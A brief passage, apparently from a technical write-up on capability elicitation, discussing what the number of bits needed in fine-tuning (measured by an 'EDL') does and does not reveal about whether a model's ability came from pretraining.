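If a small number of bits is enough, then the rule was among a fairly small set of possibilities that training could easily reach. That is strong evidence that most of what the model needed came from pretraining, but it is not evidence about how often the base model gave the right answer. Donoway and colleagues likewise note that elicitation and teaching can start from identical performance, because a latent ability may look just like a missing one until training begins.

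A large number of bits doesn't prove that the answers are new, either. A model that already solves every problem in a dataset may still need many bits to learn an unfamiliar writing style. If the solutions to the new questions are also in that style, the EDL will count those bits as useful information.
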